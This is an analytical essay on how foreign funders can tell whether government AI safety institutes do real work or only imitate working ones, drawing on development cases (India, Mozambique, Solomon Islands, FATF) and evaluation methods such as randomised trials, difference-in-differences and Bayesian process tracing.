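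Money also limits what an institution can do. In 2006 Afghanistan's government had about $105 to spend per citizen, nearly all of it aid. The US government had about five times as much per person in 1902, after adjusting for inflation, and people expected far less of it. An American-funded land survey that began in Afghanistan in 1966 had covered a fifth of the farmland by 1977 but produced no title deeds. In a later development strategy, the Afghan government nevertheless promised to start registering titles in every urban and rural area by the end of 2008.

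The same thing could happen in AI. Suppose a country hires two people to evaluate models, and parliament then requires them to certify all 200 AI systems that the government buys each year. They cannot test that many, so they begin to approve systems based on the suppliers' paperwork. After a few years, nobody trusts the certification scheme, and the evaluators have forgotten how to test models. If parliament had asked for three careful tests a year, they might have become good at testing.

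### India, Mozambique and the Solomon Islands

Pritchett and colleagues illustrate their argument with three cases that they knew well.

In 1996 a team under the economist Jean Drèze surveyed government schools in several Indian states and found that 48 per cent of rural teachers were absent. In 2001 the national government began a large programme that paid for buildings, more teachers and more training. Enrolment rose and many schools were in better condition. When the researchers went back in 2008, teacher absence was still 48 per cent, although Pritchett and colleagues describe the 2008 figure as "still very preliminary". A separate nationwide exercise found no systematic improvement in children's basic reading and arithmetic.

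The absence figure is striking because researchers measured what teachers did both before and after the reform. The programme may still have achieved something. The government had hired more teachers, so the same absence rate could mean that more teachers were present in total, and absence might have risen without the programme. But the test results are discouraging either way if the purpose was to teach more children to read.

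After its civil war, Mozambique reformed its public finances with new laws and a modern computer system for moving money. It scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on the standard framework donors use to assess how governments manage their budgets. It averaged a B on the parts of the assessment that concern laws and formal procedures, but a C on the parts that concern practice. Officials in the spending ministries said that the new system required management skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

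Mozambique is a weaker case than it first appears. A C is a passing grade, and Pritchett and colleagues say that money was moving through the system more efficiently than ever before. Mozambique's practice may have been improving more slowly than its laws, as one would expect of a reform that was going fairly well. Uganda is a better example of a wide gap. Its anti-corruption laws scored 99 out of 100, but it had the largest measured difference between law and practice, according to *Building State Capability*.

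In the Solomon Islands, donors paid for a new courthouse and jail after several years of violence in the early 2000s. Each cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was a success as a building project. Local workers built it with few setbacks, and it caught the sea breeze so well that it needed no air conditioning. But it was used twice in its first year, and the jail held only a handful of prisoners. Meanwhile, 800 cases were waiting, most of which did not need a courthouse. Magistrates seldom visited, and officials were paid only when there was money.

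A country may need a courthouse sooner or later, as defenders of counting institutions could reply. But in the Solomon Islands a shortage of magistrates and wages held up justice, and the donors spent their money on something else. A funder could make a similar mistake by buying computing equipment for a safety institute that has no access to the models it wants to test.

Three cases cannot show how common the problem is, especially when the people making the argument chose them. Pritchett and colleagues therefore also looked at data on many countries.

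### The Myanmar calculation

They worked out how fast a state had improved since independence, and how long it would take at that speed to become as capable as Singapore. They used a World Bank measure of government effectiveness, rescaled so that Somalia, the lowest, scored 1 and Singapore scored 10.

Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. If it began at Somalia's level, it had gained 1.5 points, or 0.025 points a year. At that rate, gaining the remaining 7.5 points would take another 300 years.

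The calculation assumes that Myanmar began at the bottom of the scale in 1948. Pritchett and colleagues point out that this works against their own argument, because a country that started higher must have improved more slowly. If Myanmar had started at 2, it would have gained only half a point in sixty years and would need 900 years. The calculation also assumes that progress is steady and that each point on the scale is equally hard to gain. South Korea and Singapore improved much faster than such a straight line would suggest, so the pace can change.

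The result is also very sensitive to the score. For a country sixty years after independence with a score of *s*, the number of years still to go is 60 × (10 − *s*) / (*s* − 1). If Myanmar's true score were 3 instead of 2.5, the answer would fall to 210 years, and if it were 2, the answer would rise to 480. The scores are people's judgments of how well a government works, and an error of half a point seems quite possible. On two other measures, Pritchett and colleagues get 500 and 750 years for Myanmar. When they use its actual rate of change since 1985, they get 72 years on a measure of bureaucratic quality, while on a measure of corruption Myanmar never arrives.

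The individual numbers are therefore not very reliable, and *Building State Capability* repeats that such figures are not forecasts. The general finding is more robust. On the book's later index, also a ten-point scale, most weak states had got worse between 1996 and 2012, and a country at the 90th percentile for improvement had gained 0.032 points a year. At that rate, a country would gain about a tenth of a point during a three-year grant, which no index could reliably detect. A funder of AI capacity-building should not expect a national score to show whether its grant worked. The funder would have to look at the particular office it paid for, which may improve much faster than the state around it.

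### What World Bank borrowers chose as targets

If funders reward institutions for looking right, the governments that depend most on their money should be the most likely to aim for looks. *Aiming at the Wrong Targets* (Buntaine, Parks and Buch, 2017) tested this on World Bank environment and natural resource projects, many of which try to improve public institutions.

The researchers collected more than a thousand specific targets for institutions from projects that ended between 2003 and 2011. They coded each target by whether it measured form (how an institution is organised) or function (its ability to solve a public problem). For example, creating a forestry agency would count as form, and reducing illegal logging as function.

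They then compared countries by the kind of money they received. Poorer countries can get grants and cheap loans from the World Bank, but have to meet targets to keep getting them. Other countries borrow at closer to market rates, and their access does not depend on meeting targets. A government that has to meet targets has a good reason to pick ones it is sure to meet, and it can be much surer of creating an agency than of stopping illegal logging.

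The countries that depended on cheap money were indeed more likely to choose targets about form. Brookings' *Why developing countries get stuck with weak institutions*, an account of the study by one of its authors, explains that this held after the study controlled for income per person and for whether a country already had basic institutions. The second control is important because, without it, one could object that poor countries choose to set up agencies because they have none, which is what the precondition argument recommends. Buntaine and colleagues also report that their argument had predictive power, which is harder to achieve than explaining a pattern researchers have already seen.

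This is better evidence than the three cases because the researchers looked at a whole area of lending and the result could have gone against them. But it covers only one link in the mechanism, the targets that governments chose, and a country that aimed to create a forestry agency may have ended up with a good one. The two groups of countries may also differ in ways that the adjustments missed. And Brookings gives the direction of the difference but not its size, so a funder learns little about how much different terms would change.

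The UN Secretary-General has suggested milestone payments for a Global Fund for AI. These payments would carry the same risk if governments helped choose the milestones.

Pritchett and colleagues favour a different arrangement called Cash on Delivery. The donor and the government agree on a result, the government decides how to achieve it, and the donor pays once a third party has confirmed it. This still ties money to targets, but the targets concern how well institutions work. Terence Wood, who had worked for New Zealand's aid programme, argues in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011) that leaders in badly governed countries often could not deliver the result however much they wanted the money, so the countries in greatest need would get the least aid. His objection seems strong for AI, since a government with no evaluators can hardly borrow against a payment it will receive only once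 it has them.

### Copying that worked

Krause's main complaint is that governments copy each other all the time and often benefit. In the late nineteenth century, Japan took its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia. It chose the Prussian army for its reputation as the best, "though nobody knew why specifically" (Krause 2012, *Development*), rather than after careful study of its own needs. Japan then adapted what it had copied, and the institutions worked.

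His example from Sweden is closer to the dispute about AI indices. When Swedish officials reformed their budget process in the 1990s, they looked at a new index that compared European budget institutions by their formal rules and put Sweden near Italy. The officials disliked being in what they called the "spaghetti league" and changed the rules. A score for form therefore helped bring about a real reform, as people who compile AI readiness indices hope theirs will.

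Krause accepts that copying can go badly. He cites a survey by Andrews in which most of 31 African governments were pursuing the same few budget reforms, even though rich countries differ widely in how they run their budgets. He finds it inconceivable that all these governments needed the same reforms. He thinks the important question is whether a government can adapt what it copies.

Pritchett and colleagues would agree with much of this. They don't object to copying a vaccine, which works in much the same way everywhere, but they are concerned about jobs that require many people to use their judgment, such as teaching or settling disputes. They also note that the Netherlands gets good results from a school system very unlike its neighbours', so the form of the system cannot be what produces the results. The two sides mostly disagree about how often governments manage to adapt, but neither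 has counted, and Krause's examples of success are as selective as the examples of failure he is answering.

AI evaluation includes some work that can be copied and some that requires judgment. A new institute can download a standard test and run it on a model, and it should get roughly the same score as an institute in London. Getting a model to perform as well as it can, or deciding whether a result should worry the institute's own country, takes much more judgment. A new institute can probably learn to run standard tests quickly by copying others, and it could then learn the rest through practice. But it could also stop there, and its reports would look much the same to anyone who did not know the subject.

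Wood also points out that measures of governance have hardly moved in many poor countries, yet people there live longer and more of their children go to school. Perhaps imperfect copies of health ministries work well enough. Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge these gains but say they are concerned with deliberate reforms that have repeatedly failed. Wood's point is still a reason not to judge a programme by general governance scores, because a state can score badly and still do something useful.

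### Whether the theory could turn out to be wrong

People who believe in mimicry can use it to explain almost any result. They can say that a failed institution was an imitation, that a successful one must have adapted what it copied and so was never an imitation, and that one which succeeded for a while and then declined had only superficial success. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock come close to this when they discuss organisations that fail because politicians fill them with their supporters. They compare such an organisation to a patient with a weak immune system and say that if patronage had not killed it, something else would have, which seems to explain any failure equally well.

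The theory makes predictions that can fail, provided someone says beforehand what the institution is for and how to measure it. Its predictions would have failed if teacher absence in India had fallen after 2001, or if World Bank borrowers had chosen the same targets regardless of how they got their money. But few results alone don't prove that a safety institute is an imitation. It might be new, companies might refuse it access to their models, or its findings might be secret.

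### What governments want from an institution

Krause thinks governments that adopt foreign institutions often do so knowingly, though the word "mimicry" can suggest that they don't know any better. Around 2000, poor countries had to write poverty reduction strategies to get debt relief and cheap loans. Many of these documents fitted badly with how the governments worked, but writing one was a much easier way to get money than raising taxes. Krause argues that governments will keep adopting such reforms for as long as donors pay for them.

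This objection is weaker than it seems, because Pritchett and colleagues also describe mimicry as a sensible response to the rewards on offer. But a government that sets up a safety institute to gain a seat at international meetings, or to reassure investors, may get what it wanted even if the institute can't evaluate a model. That failure would then be a problem for the foreign funder and the country's citizens, whose interests may differ from those of its ministers.

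Krause most strongly criticizes a different situation, which he calls institutional ventriloquism, where the government is too divided to have any intention of its own and foreign advisers design, plan and carry out a reform. In a study of eight countries recovering from conflict, seven had tried to introduce multi-year budget plans and only one had succeeded. In most of them, the attempt took up the time of scarce staff who were still struggling to produce a reliable one-year budget. Similarly, a ministry with four people who understand AI could have all four tied up working on a strategy that consultants are writing for it.

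### Telling a young safety institute from an imitation

None of this shows that any existing safety institute is an imitation. The oldest are three years old, and an institute that will eventually work well may look the same for some time as one that never will. Both will have a director, a website and a plan, and may belong to the international network.

An observation helps distinguish a working institute from an imitation only if it is much more likely for one than for the other. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a funder initially gives an institute a 50 per cent chance of being a working one. If 90 per cent of working institutes and 85 per cent of imitations publish a testing strategy, seeing one raises that chance to only 51 per cent. If 60 per cent of working institutes but only 10 per cent of imitations have changed a borrowed test after finding that it missed something, learning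 of such a change raises the chance from 50 to 86 per cent. A long list of documents may therefore be worth less than one good example of somebody solving a problem.

The development cases suggest what to check at a safety institute. Hardly anybody used the Solomon Islands courthouse, which was an obvious sign of trouble. The equivalent for a safety institute would be computing equipment that sits idle except when foreign experts visit. In India, the researchers counted the teachers who were in school. A funder could likewise ask how many of the evaluators it trained spent most of last month evaluating models. An outsider could look for a gap like Mozambique's by comparing the records of a few randomly chosen past evaluations with the institute's written procedure.

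It would also help to ask the staff to explain one evaluation without their consultants in the room. Staff who did the work should be able to say why they chose a test and what result would have changed their advice. If only the consultants can answer, the institute may be closer to what Krause calls ventriloquism.

Another good sign is that an institute reports bad news. *Building State Capability* describes how organisations that depend on appearances avoid collecting evidence about their performance. An institute that only imitated a working one would have little reason to record its own mistakes or tell its minister that a favoured system is unsafe. A lack of such reports is weaker evidence in the other direction, because much of the work is confidential.

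A new institute might fail most of these checks in its first year and pass them in its third, and the improvement would be more informative than either result alone. Staff could also stage some of the signs if they knew that funding depended on them, so a funder would eventually need measures that are hard to fake.

If an institute still does badly, the funder should check whether it has too many duties for its staff before deciding what is wrong. Five people with forty legal duties will produce poor work even if they are excellent evaluators who care about the result, and they need fewer duties. If an institute has plenty of staff, few duties and good access to models, neither workload nor access explains its poor work, and giving it more money would probably make things worse.

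## How to show that a programme caused a change

An institute may pass all of these checks even if the funder's training of its staff made little difference. It may have hired well, copied a neighbour, or improved because the free testing tools improved. Before taking credit, the funder has to show that the training caused at least some of the change.

Some evaluators want a comparison group of similar institutes that did not get the programme, which they use to estimate what would have happened without it. They aim to attribute the change to the programme. Others think that institutional change usually involves too few cases and too many causes for such a comparison. They prefer to investigate one case closely, and mostly settle for the weaker claim that the programme contributed to the change.

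### The case for a comparison group

The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guidance on evaluation, describes several ways to make a comparison. One is a randomised trial, in which the organisers draw lots to decide who gets the programme. Without a lottery, the keenest and best-run institutes would probably apply first, and they might have improved anyway. With enough participants, a lottery spreads such differences roughly evenly between those who get the programme and those who don't, including ones nobody thought to measure.

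If turning anyone away is politically impossible, the organisers can train everybody but draw lots for the order. Suppose they train twelve governments in three yearly groups of four. In the first year, the eight governments still waiting serve as the comparison. This staggered rollout is easier to defend to the governments, but the comparison disappears once the final group is trained, so the organisers learn little about whether the benefits last. A government that expects training next year may also put off hiring evaluators until then, which would make the training look more effective than it is.

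If the programme has already chosen its participants, an evaluator can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among participants with the change among non-participants. If only one country took part, the evaluator may be able to build a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other countries whose combined results closely matched that country's before the programme began. Suppose a blend of 60 per cent country B and 40 per cent country C matched country A for years. A then gets help and scores 50, while B scores 44 and C scores 34. The blend scores 0.6 × 44 + 0.4 × 34 = 40, so the estimated effect is 10 points. A synthetic control needs a long record from before the programme, and even the oldest safety institutes are too young to have one.

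For those who favour comparison groups, *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) is a good example of a trial that tested institution-building itself. It studied 236 villages in Sierra Leone, about half of which were chosen by lottery to take part in a programme called GoBifo. Each chosen village received $4,667 and roughly six months of a facilitator's time spread over three and a half years. The programme set up village development committees and required women and young adults to help run its projects.

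After the programme ended, the researchers offered every village vouchers for building materials, which a village could use only if it raised some money of its own. Of the villages without the programme, 54 per cent used the vouchers, compared with 52 per cent of those with it. The margin of error was about 12 points either way, so this result alone does not rule out a modest effect, but a combined score for 17 outcomes from the exercise showed no difference either. The researchers also watched each village hold a meeting to choose between a gift of salt and one of batteries. On average, about 25 women came and two of them spoke, and the programme had no detectable effect on either number.

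GoBifo improved schools and latrines, and there was more trade in the villages that had it. It also set up committees in nearly all of them, so counting committees would have made the programme look successful. But roughly half of the comparison villages also had a committee by 2009. A funder who claimed credit for every committee would have overstated the programme's effect on the number of committees about twofold, and would have missed that the villages were no better at organising themselves.

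### Three answers from one set of scores

Suppose a funder trains several safety institutes. It gives them, and some similar institutes that got no training, the same kind of test in evaluating models before and after the course. (Designing a test that institutes can't easily game is a separate problem.) The invented average scores are:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained institutes | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
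| Other institutes | 32% | 47% | 15 points |

Scores at the trained institutes rose from 30 to 55, a gain of 25 points. Scores at the other institutes rose from 32 to 47 without the training, perhaps because better tools came out or because people do better the second time they take a test. The difference-in-differences estimate of the training's effect is therefore (55 − 30) − (47 − 32) = 10 points, though the funder would probably report 25. Comparing only the final scores would give 8 points, because it ignores that the trained institutes started 2 points behind.

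The estimate of 10 depends on the assumption that the trained institutes would also have gained 15 points without the course. No one can observe that, but earlier scores can make it more or less believable. If the trained group had gained 9 points over the previous year and the other group only 4, the trained institutes were already improving faster, and about half of the estimated effect might have nothing to do with the course.

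### When institutes learn from each other

A comparison is also unreliable if the programme affects institutes in the comparison group. Members of the international network of safety institutes share methods and test models together, so someone who took the course could easily pass the exercises on to a colleague abroad.

Suppose that 5 of the 15 points gained by the untrained institutes came from such sharing. Without the course, they would have gained only 10 points and, on the same assumption as before, so would the trained ones. The true effect on the trained institutes is then 25 − 10 = 15 points, but the comparison gives 10. The funder would underrate the course because it helped more institutes than expected. If all the institutes had eventually learned the material equally well, the estimated effect would be zero.

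The estimate can also be too high, because trained institutes might use their new reputation to hire evaluators away from untrained ones. If the untrained institutes would have gained 20 points without losing staff, the true effect of the training is only 5 points, half the estimate.

Casey and colleagues thought this sort of leakage was unlikely in Sierra Leone, because the villages were far apart and the grants were modest. Safety institutes are far fewer, and their staff meet regularly. A funder could train every institute in one region and none in another, but would then be comparing perhaps three or four regions instead of a dozen institutes. A cheap and perhaps more practical alternative would be to ask the untrained institutes what they had borrowed from the course and, if they had borrowed a lot, to report the estimate of the course's effect as a probable minimum.

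### How much six institutes can prove

Small numbers limit a trial even if nobody shares anything. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as theirs if the programme had no effect. A one-sided p-value counts only results that favour the programme.

Suppose a funder picks three of six institutes at random and trains them, and all three then improve more than any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three institutes from six. If the training did nothing, each institute would have improved by the same amount whether or not it was chosen, so the chance of picking the three biggest improvers was 1 in 20. This gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with six institutes split this way, however large the gap between the two groups.

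If the funder picks one institute out of ten at random to train, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, because that institute has a one in ten chance of improving the most even if the training has no effect. Many researchers call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The trial with ten institutes can't meet that standard whatever its results, though the trial with six just can.

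Even the six-institute trial would usually miss a useful effect. Suppose that training adds 10 points, and that institutes' improvements otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. All three trained institutes would then improve more than all three untrained ones only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the result would not reach the 0.05 significance level, even though the training had worked. A funder who read this as proof of failure would often cancel a good programme.

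A more even split helps a lot, because training five of ten institutes lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/252. But the network has only ten members, so all of them would have to take part, and they are the institutes most likely to share what they learn.

### Contribution analysis and process tracing

Many programmes have fewer than six cases. White and Phillips (2012) give capacity-building in a single organisation as an example of a population of one, where an evaluator can't run a significance test.

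The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for such situations. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, recommends it where an experiment isn't practical. The evaluator starts with a theory of change, which sets out how each step in a programme should lead to the next and what else has to be true for that to happen. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014), divide the work into six steps:

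1. Define the causal question and decide how much confidence the answer needs.
2. Write out the theory of change, including its risks and the other things that could have produced the result.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists.
4. Assemble an account of the programme's contribution and look for its weakest links.
5. Collect new evidence about those links.
6. Revise the account, and go back to step 5 if the evidence is still weak.

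The evaluator can reasonably claim that the programme contributed to the change if the theory was plausible, the programme was carried out as planned, the expected steps followed, and other influences were either shown to be unimportant or included in the explanation.

*Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) describes a programme as a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result. Suppose an institute reports a flaw in an AI model, and the company fixes it because it also has an engineer free to work on it and a manager willing to delay a release. The report made a difference if the engineer and the manager would not have been enough without it, but it couldn't have produced the fix alone. A newspaper story might have led to the same fix through a different package of causes.

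Contribution analysis gives little guidance on how strong a piece of evidence is. Befani and Mayne therefore combine it with process tracing, a method political scientists use to explain single events by looking for the traces each possible cause should have left.

In one imaginary example, a programme trains teachers to support girls better, and girls' test scores then rise. A rival explanation is that a local garment factory closed, giving girls who had worked there more time to study. If the training was responsible, it must at least have reached a good number of teachers. If the closure was responsible, the factory must have employed many girls, and they must have gained free time rather than extra housework. These conditions are called hoop tests because an explanation must pass through the hoop to remain possible. If no factory closed, the evaluator can rule out that explanation.

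Passing a hoop test does little to prove that an explanation is true. To prove it, the evaluator needs a smoking gun, which is evidence that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were true. A piece of evidence can also be both a hoop test and a smoking gun, or neither. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, reports simpler names for the two main types. A smoking gun is evidence that a believer in the programme would "love to see", and a hoop test looks for evidence that the same person would "hate not to see".

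### Tracing a fix back to a report

Evaluators can apply this idea numerically with Bayes' rule. Suppose a safety institute reports a flaw to a company and the company later fixes it. Based on similar cases, an evaluator estimates a 0.3 probability that the report caused the fix. The company might instead have found the flaw itself or heard about it from a customer.

The evaluator then finds a company record, written and dated when the engineers approved the fix, that cites the institute's report as the reason. The evaluator estimates a 0.6 probability of finding such a record if the report caused the fix (companies don't write everything down) and a 0.05 probability if it did not. All these numbers are invented.

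In 1,000 cases like this one, the report would have caused the fix in 300, and 180 of those would leave such a record. It would not have caused the fix in the other 700, and 35 of those would leave a record anyway. The report was therefore the cause in 180 of the 215 cases with a record:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 0.84

One document has raised the probability that the report caused the fix from 0.3 to about 0.84, because the document was twelve times as likely to exist if this were true as if it were false.

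Now suppose the evaluator knows only that the report came before the fix. If the report caused the fix, the probability of this order is 1. If it didn't, the probability is still high, say 0.8, because the case came up for review only because a fix followed a report. Knowing the order therefore raises the probability that the report caused the fix only from 0.3 to 0.35. The timing is a good hoop test, because a report that arrived after the fix could not have caused it. But passing the test adds almost no support for the institute's claim, and many annual reports contain no stronger evidence.

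Praise from the institute's own director is no better evidence. If the probability that the director would credit the report is 0.95 when it was the cause and 0.8 when it was not, hearing the director credit it raises the probability that it was the cause to about 0.34. Befani and Mayne similarly point out that anyone with a stake in a project would probably have praised it anyway.

An evaluator who searches the company's records properly and finds no mention of the report should become more doubtful. With the same numbers, the probability falls from 0.3 to about 0.15. But if the company refuses to open its records, the evaluator doesn't know whether they mention the report. Companies will probably refuse often, since much of this work is confidential.

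The result depends on the numbers the evaluator puts in. An evaluator who starts at 0.1 instead of 0.3 ends at 0.57 after seeing the same record. An evaluator can also easily count the same evidence twice. If an email only repeats what the company record says, but an evaluator who started at 0.3 treats it as a second, equally strong discovery, the probability rises to about 0.98.

Even a conclusive record doesn't show how large the effect was. The company's engineers might have been due to check the same part of the model a week later. The report would then have caused this fix, but the public would have gained only a week's protection. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, from a guide by the development research institute IIED, says the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate a programme's net effect.

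### When proof gets in the way of the work

Dan Honig, who studies how aid agencies manage their staff, worries instead that staff who have to meet fixed targets may stop using what they know about local conditions. Honig (2019) accepts that managers who can't see what their employees are doing need some control over them, but argues that too much is also a risk.

Suppose a funder sends an adviser to a ministry with a target of training 20 officials to evaluate models. The adviser finds that the ministry's contracts give it no access to the models it buys, so the officials would have nothing to practise on. Rewriting the standard contract would do more good, but it does not count towards the target, so the adviser runs the course anyway.

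Honig proposes letting field staff steer projects by their own judgement, which he calls "navigation by judgement". He supports this with eight paired case studies and a database of over 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies, according to the University of Oxford's *Navigation by judgment*. So the best-known argument for relying on judgement is itself based partly on comparing large numbers of projects.

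In a passage from his book that Cochrane quotes, Honig calls judgement only a "second-best strategy", to use when it is less bad than the distortions of control from above. *Choices, choices*, from IGC, a research centre on economic growth, points out that judgement also depends on staff who care about the result, and proposes better hiring as the answer.

Judgement is a good way to run the contract project, but outsiders can't use it to tell whether the project worked. The adviser could write down a prediction, for example that the ministry will have access to two models within six months of changing the contract. The funder could check this later, and the adviser would still be free to change course.

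### Why the comparison camp distrusts good stories

People who want comparison groups worry that an investigation of one case will nearly always find that the programme helped. White and Phillips explain how this can happen even when nobody lies. Monitoring shows that change occurred, records show that the programme's activities took place, and participants say the activities mattered. The evaluator then concludes that each step led to the next.

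People are poor judges of what caused a change, particularly of their own part in it. White and Phillips give the World Bank as an example. When an economy improved after the Bank lent money for reforms, the Bank credited the reforms. When the economy did not improve, the Bank usually blamed the government for not carrying them out. It also tended to date a country's reforms from the Bank's first loan, and so overlooked years of earlier work by the government.

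The people an evaluator interviews may also want to be polite. In Madagascar, patients whose interviewer seemed to be connected to a clinic reported more satisfaction with it than people in the same areas reported in household surveys. There was no such gap in more objective measures, such as whether the clinic had supplies. Evaluators may have reasons to be lenient too, such as friendship with the programme's staff or the hope of another contract.

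This is a serious problem for the company record in the invented case, because a company that wants good relations with a government institute might credit the institute's report with a fix that was already under way. If the chance of finding such a record when the report did not cause the fix is 0.2 rather than 0.05, the probability that the report caused the fix falls from 0.84 to 0.56. A private message between engineers would be better evidence than a letter of thanks, because engineers writing to each other have no reason to please the institute.

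In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, Mayne (2019) argues that a contribution claim should depend on a sound theory of change and evidence about its steps, and that the opinions of the people involved are not central. White and Phillips think single-case methods can establish causes if evaluators write out rival explanations, build a careful timeline, talk to people outside the programme and plan their interviews in advance. Befani adds that findings are more credible when evaluators state how confident they are in each one.

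This reply works for careful evaluations, but there may not be many of them. Befani warns that few evaluators have experience with the Bayesian method and that it takes some effort to learn. The evaluator also has to choose the probabilities, and one who picks them after reading the evidence can reach almost any answer. It would be better to write them down first, ideally with someone who doubts the programme.

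Researchers who use a comparison group can still be tempted to pick the results that make a good story. Casey and colleagues measured 62 outcomes related to villagers' ability to act together. Seven showed a statistically significant difference, three in the programme's favour and four against it. A researcher free to choose could have published the three as a success or the four as a warning, and both accounts would have been wrong. The team had agreed its hypotheses with the programme's managers in 2005 and fixed the exact measures before analysing the final data. BITSS's *A pre-analysis plan example* reports that a World Bank evaluation of the same programme, which had no registered plan, found more positive effects, but says it is hard to tell whether selective reporting was the reason.

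### Why the other camp finds comparisons too narrow

People who prefer to investigate single cases object that comparison groups can answer only a few questions, often not the important ones. The *Magenta Book* says that comparisons work best when a programme is distinct and stable, affects many people and has a large effect within a short time. AI safety programmes rarely fit that description, because instructors have to rewrite exercises whenever models change and an institute may need years to turn better skills into better decisions.

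Even a successful comparison may not show a funder which part of a programme worked. A gain of 10 points could come from the lectures, from the computing time that came with the course, or from meeting people at other institutes. The funder would need to know which before repeating the course elsewhere. Funders who insist on trials may also pay mainly for short courses, because those are easy to test, and neglect slower work on laws or budgets.

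White and Phillips reply that people give up on comparisons too quickly. A complicated programme can still have a measurable overall effect, and knowing that effect is useful before anyone understands all its causes. Bringing electricity to villages may change incomes and schooling in many ways, but researchers can still compare villages with and without it. They can also investigate how the changes came about.

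White and Phillips also point out that a comparison doesn't always require excluding anybody. In an encouragement design, the programme is open to everyone, but a randomly chosen half are encouraged to join. Suppose a free course is open to 200 officials, and the organisers personally invite 100 of them. Sixty of the invited officials attend, compared with 20 of the others, and the invited group later scores 4 points higher on average. The invitation brought in an extra 40 per cent of the group, so the course raised those extra people's scores by about 4 / 0.4 = 10 points on average, provided the invitation itself didn't affect anyone's score.

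This addresses the objection about narrowness better than the problem of small numbers. An invitation scheme won't help a funder who has supported one institute in one country, and White and Phillips accept that such cases need other methods. The two camps therefore disagree less about single institutes than about mid-sized programmes, such as a course for a dozen governments, where a comparison is possible but would be weak.

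### Training, single institutes and global norms

Training is the kind of capacity-building best suited to a comparison, especially if the funder draws lots among people instead of institutes, because a popular course can have hundreds of applicants while there may be only ten institutes. The Global Center on AI Governance let everybody into its oversubscribed online course at once, which left no comparison group. It could have drawn lots for the 200 places, tested all the applicants six months later, and then offered the course to the rest.

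If colleagues in the same ministry are likely to share what they learn, the organisers should choose by lot which ministries receive the training, rather than which officials. The result would show whether the officials had learned to evaluate models, but not whether their governments made better use of evaluations. To find that out, the evaluator could trace what happened to the first evaluations that a few of the trained officials carried out back at work.

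For a single institute, process tracing is usually the best choice. If the institute picks the cases, it will suggest its greatest successes, and an evaluator who examines only those will learn that the institute sometimes matters but not how often. It would be better to draw ten of its reports at random and trace what happened after each one. Ten is too few for a precise success rate, but the funder should still be told if nothing followed from nine of them.

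An institute can also run trials on its own work. Suppose it finds 80 minor flaws in a year. It could report all of them to the companies immediately, then call a week later about 40 chosen at random. If companies fix 30 of those 40 and 20 of the other 40, the calls probably help. The trial would teach staff something useful about how to do their job without hiding any flaw from a company, though it would not show how much safer the institute makes anyone overall.

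A global norm, such as an expectation that companies let outsiders test their models before release, is the hardest change to attribute to a programme. Every government hears about the norm at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare with, and dozens of organisations will have argued for it. A funder can probably ask for no more than contribution analysis, with process tracing for the most important steps. This will produce a judgement about whether the programme helped, but no reliable estimate of how much.

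The Digital Cooperation Fund's claim about the resolution behind the Geneva Dialogue is of this kind, and its evidence so far is about as informative as knowing that a report came before a fix. Stronger evidence would be a paragraph of the resolution that first appeared in one of the project's papers, along with a dated message from the diplomat who brought it into the talks. That would show influence on the wording, though governments might still have passed a similar resolution without the project. The evaluator should also look for evidence that would disprove the claim, such as a record showing that governments had settled that paragraph before the project began.

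## What other fields found when they checked for results

Few AI safety programmes are old enough for an evaluator to trace their effects in this way. But in other fields, governments have spent decades adopting rules, setting up agencies and training officials, and people have sometimes checked whether it worked. The largest records concern money laundering and pandemics, where assessors have scored most countries. Evaluations of training and tax advice are narrower, but the programmes they cover are much more like the ones AI funders pay for.

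### Why money-laundering assessors began to rate results

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that criminals can safely spend them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international rules against it in 40 recommendations. For example, countries are supposed to make laundering a crime, require banks to check who their customers are, and set up a financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports of suspicious payments and passes its findings to the police. Experts from other governments visit each country and rate how well it complies.

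A country can do all this and still catch hardly any launderers. FATF therefore announced in February 2013 that assessors would also rate whether each country's laws and institutions were "producing the expected results" (FATF 2013). It still valued rules, which it called the "fundamental building blocks" of a system. This resembles the precondition argument for counting institutions, but FATF no longer assumed that results would follow.

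The new check covers 11 outcomes, including whether the authorities investigate laundering and punish the offenders, and whether they confiscate the proceeds of crime. Assessors rate a country's rules on confiscation mostly by reading its laws, but they rate the outcome by looking at what the country has actually confiscated and whether that is reasonable given the crimes committed there.

FATF rates each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low, and treats the top two ratings as satisfactory. Despite its name, a moderate rating means that a country needs major improvements.

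### Better rules and poor results

By the end of 2021, assessors had published reports on 120 of 205 countries and territories. According to FATF (2022), satisfactory compliance with the rules had risen from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent, but the figure for effectiveness was only 21 per cent.

A note to FATF's chart indicates that both percentages are averages across ratings, although FATF's summary describes the 76 per cent as a share of countries. Each country gets 40 ratings for its rules and 11 for its results. About 76 per cent of the ratings for rules were satisfactory, compared with about 21 per cent of the ratings for results. A typical country did well on a few outcomes and badly on the rest, so the second figure is not the share of countries with effective systems.

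The gap was much wider in some areas than in others:

| Area | Countries with satisfactory rules | Countries with satisfactory results |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with other countries | 82–91%, depending on the rule | About half |
| Investigating and prosecuting laundering | Nearly 85%, across the rules on criminal justice | 9% |
| Supervising banks and other businesses | Almost 90%, for supervisors' legal powers | 10% |
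| Finding out who really owns a company | 52% | 9% |

Countries did worst on prevention by private firms, such as banks, lawyers and estate agents. Only 3 per cent of countries had satisfactory results, and none of those countries was a full member of FATF, whose members include most of the world's largest economies.

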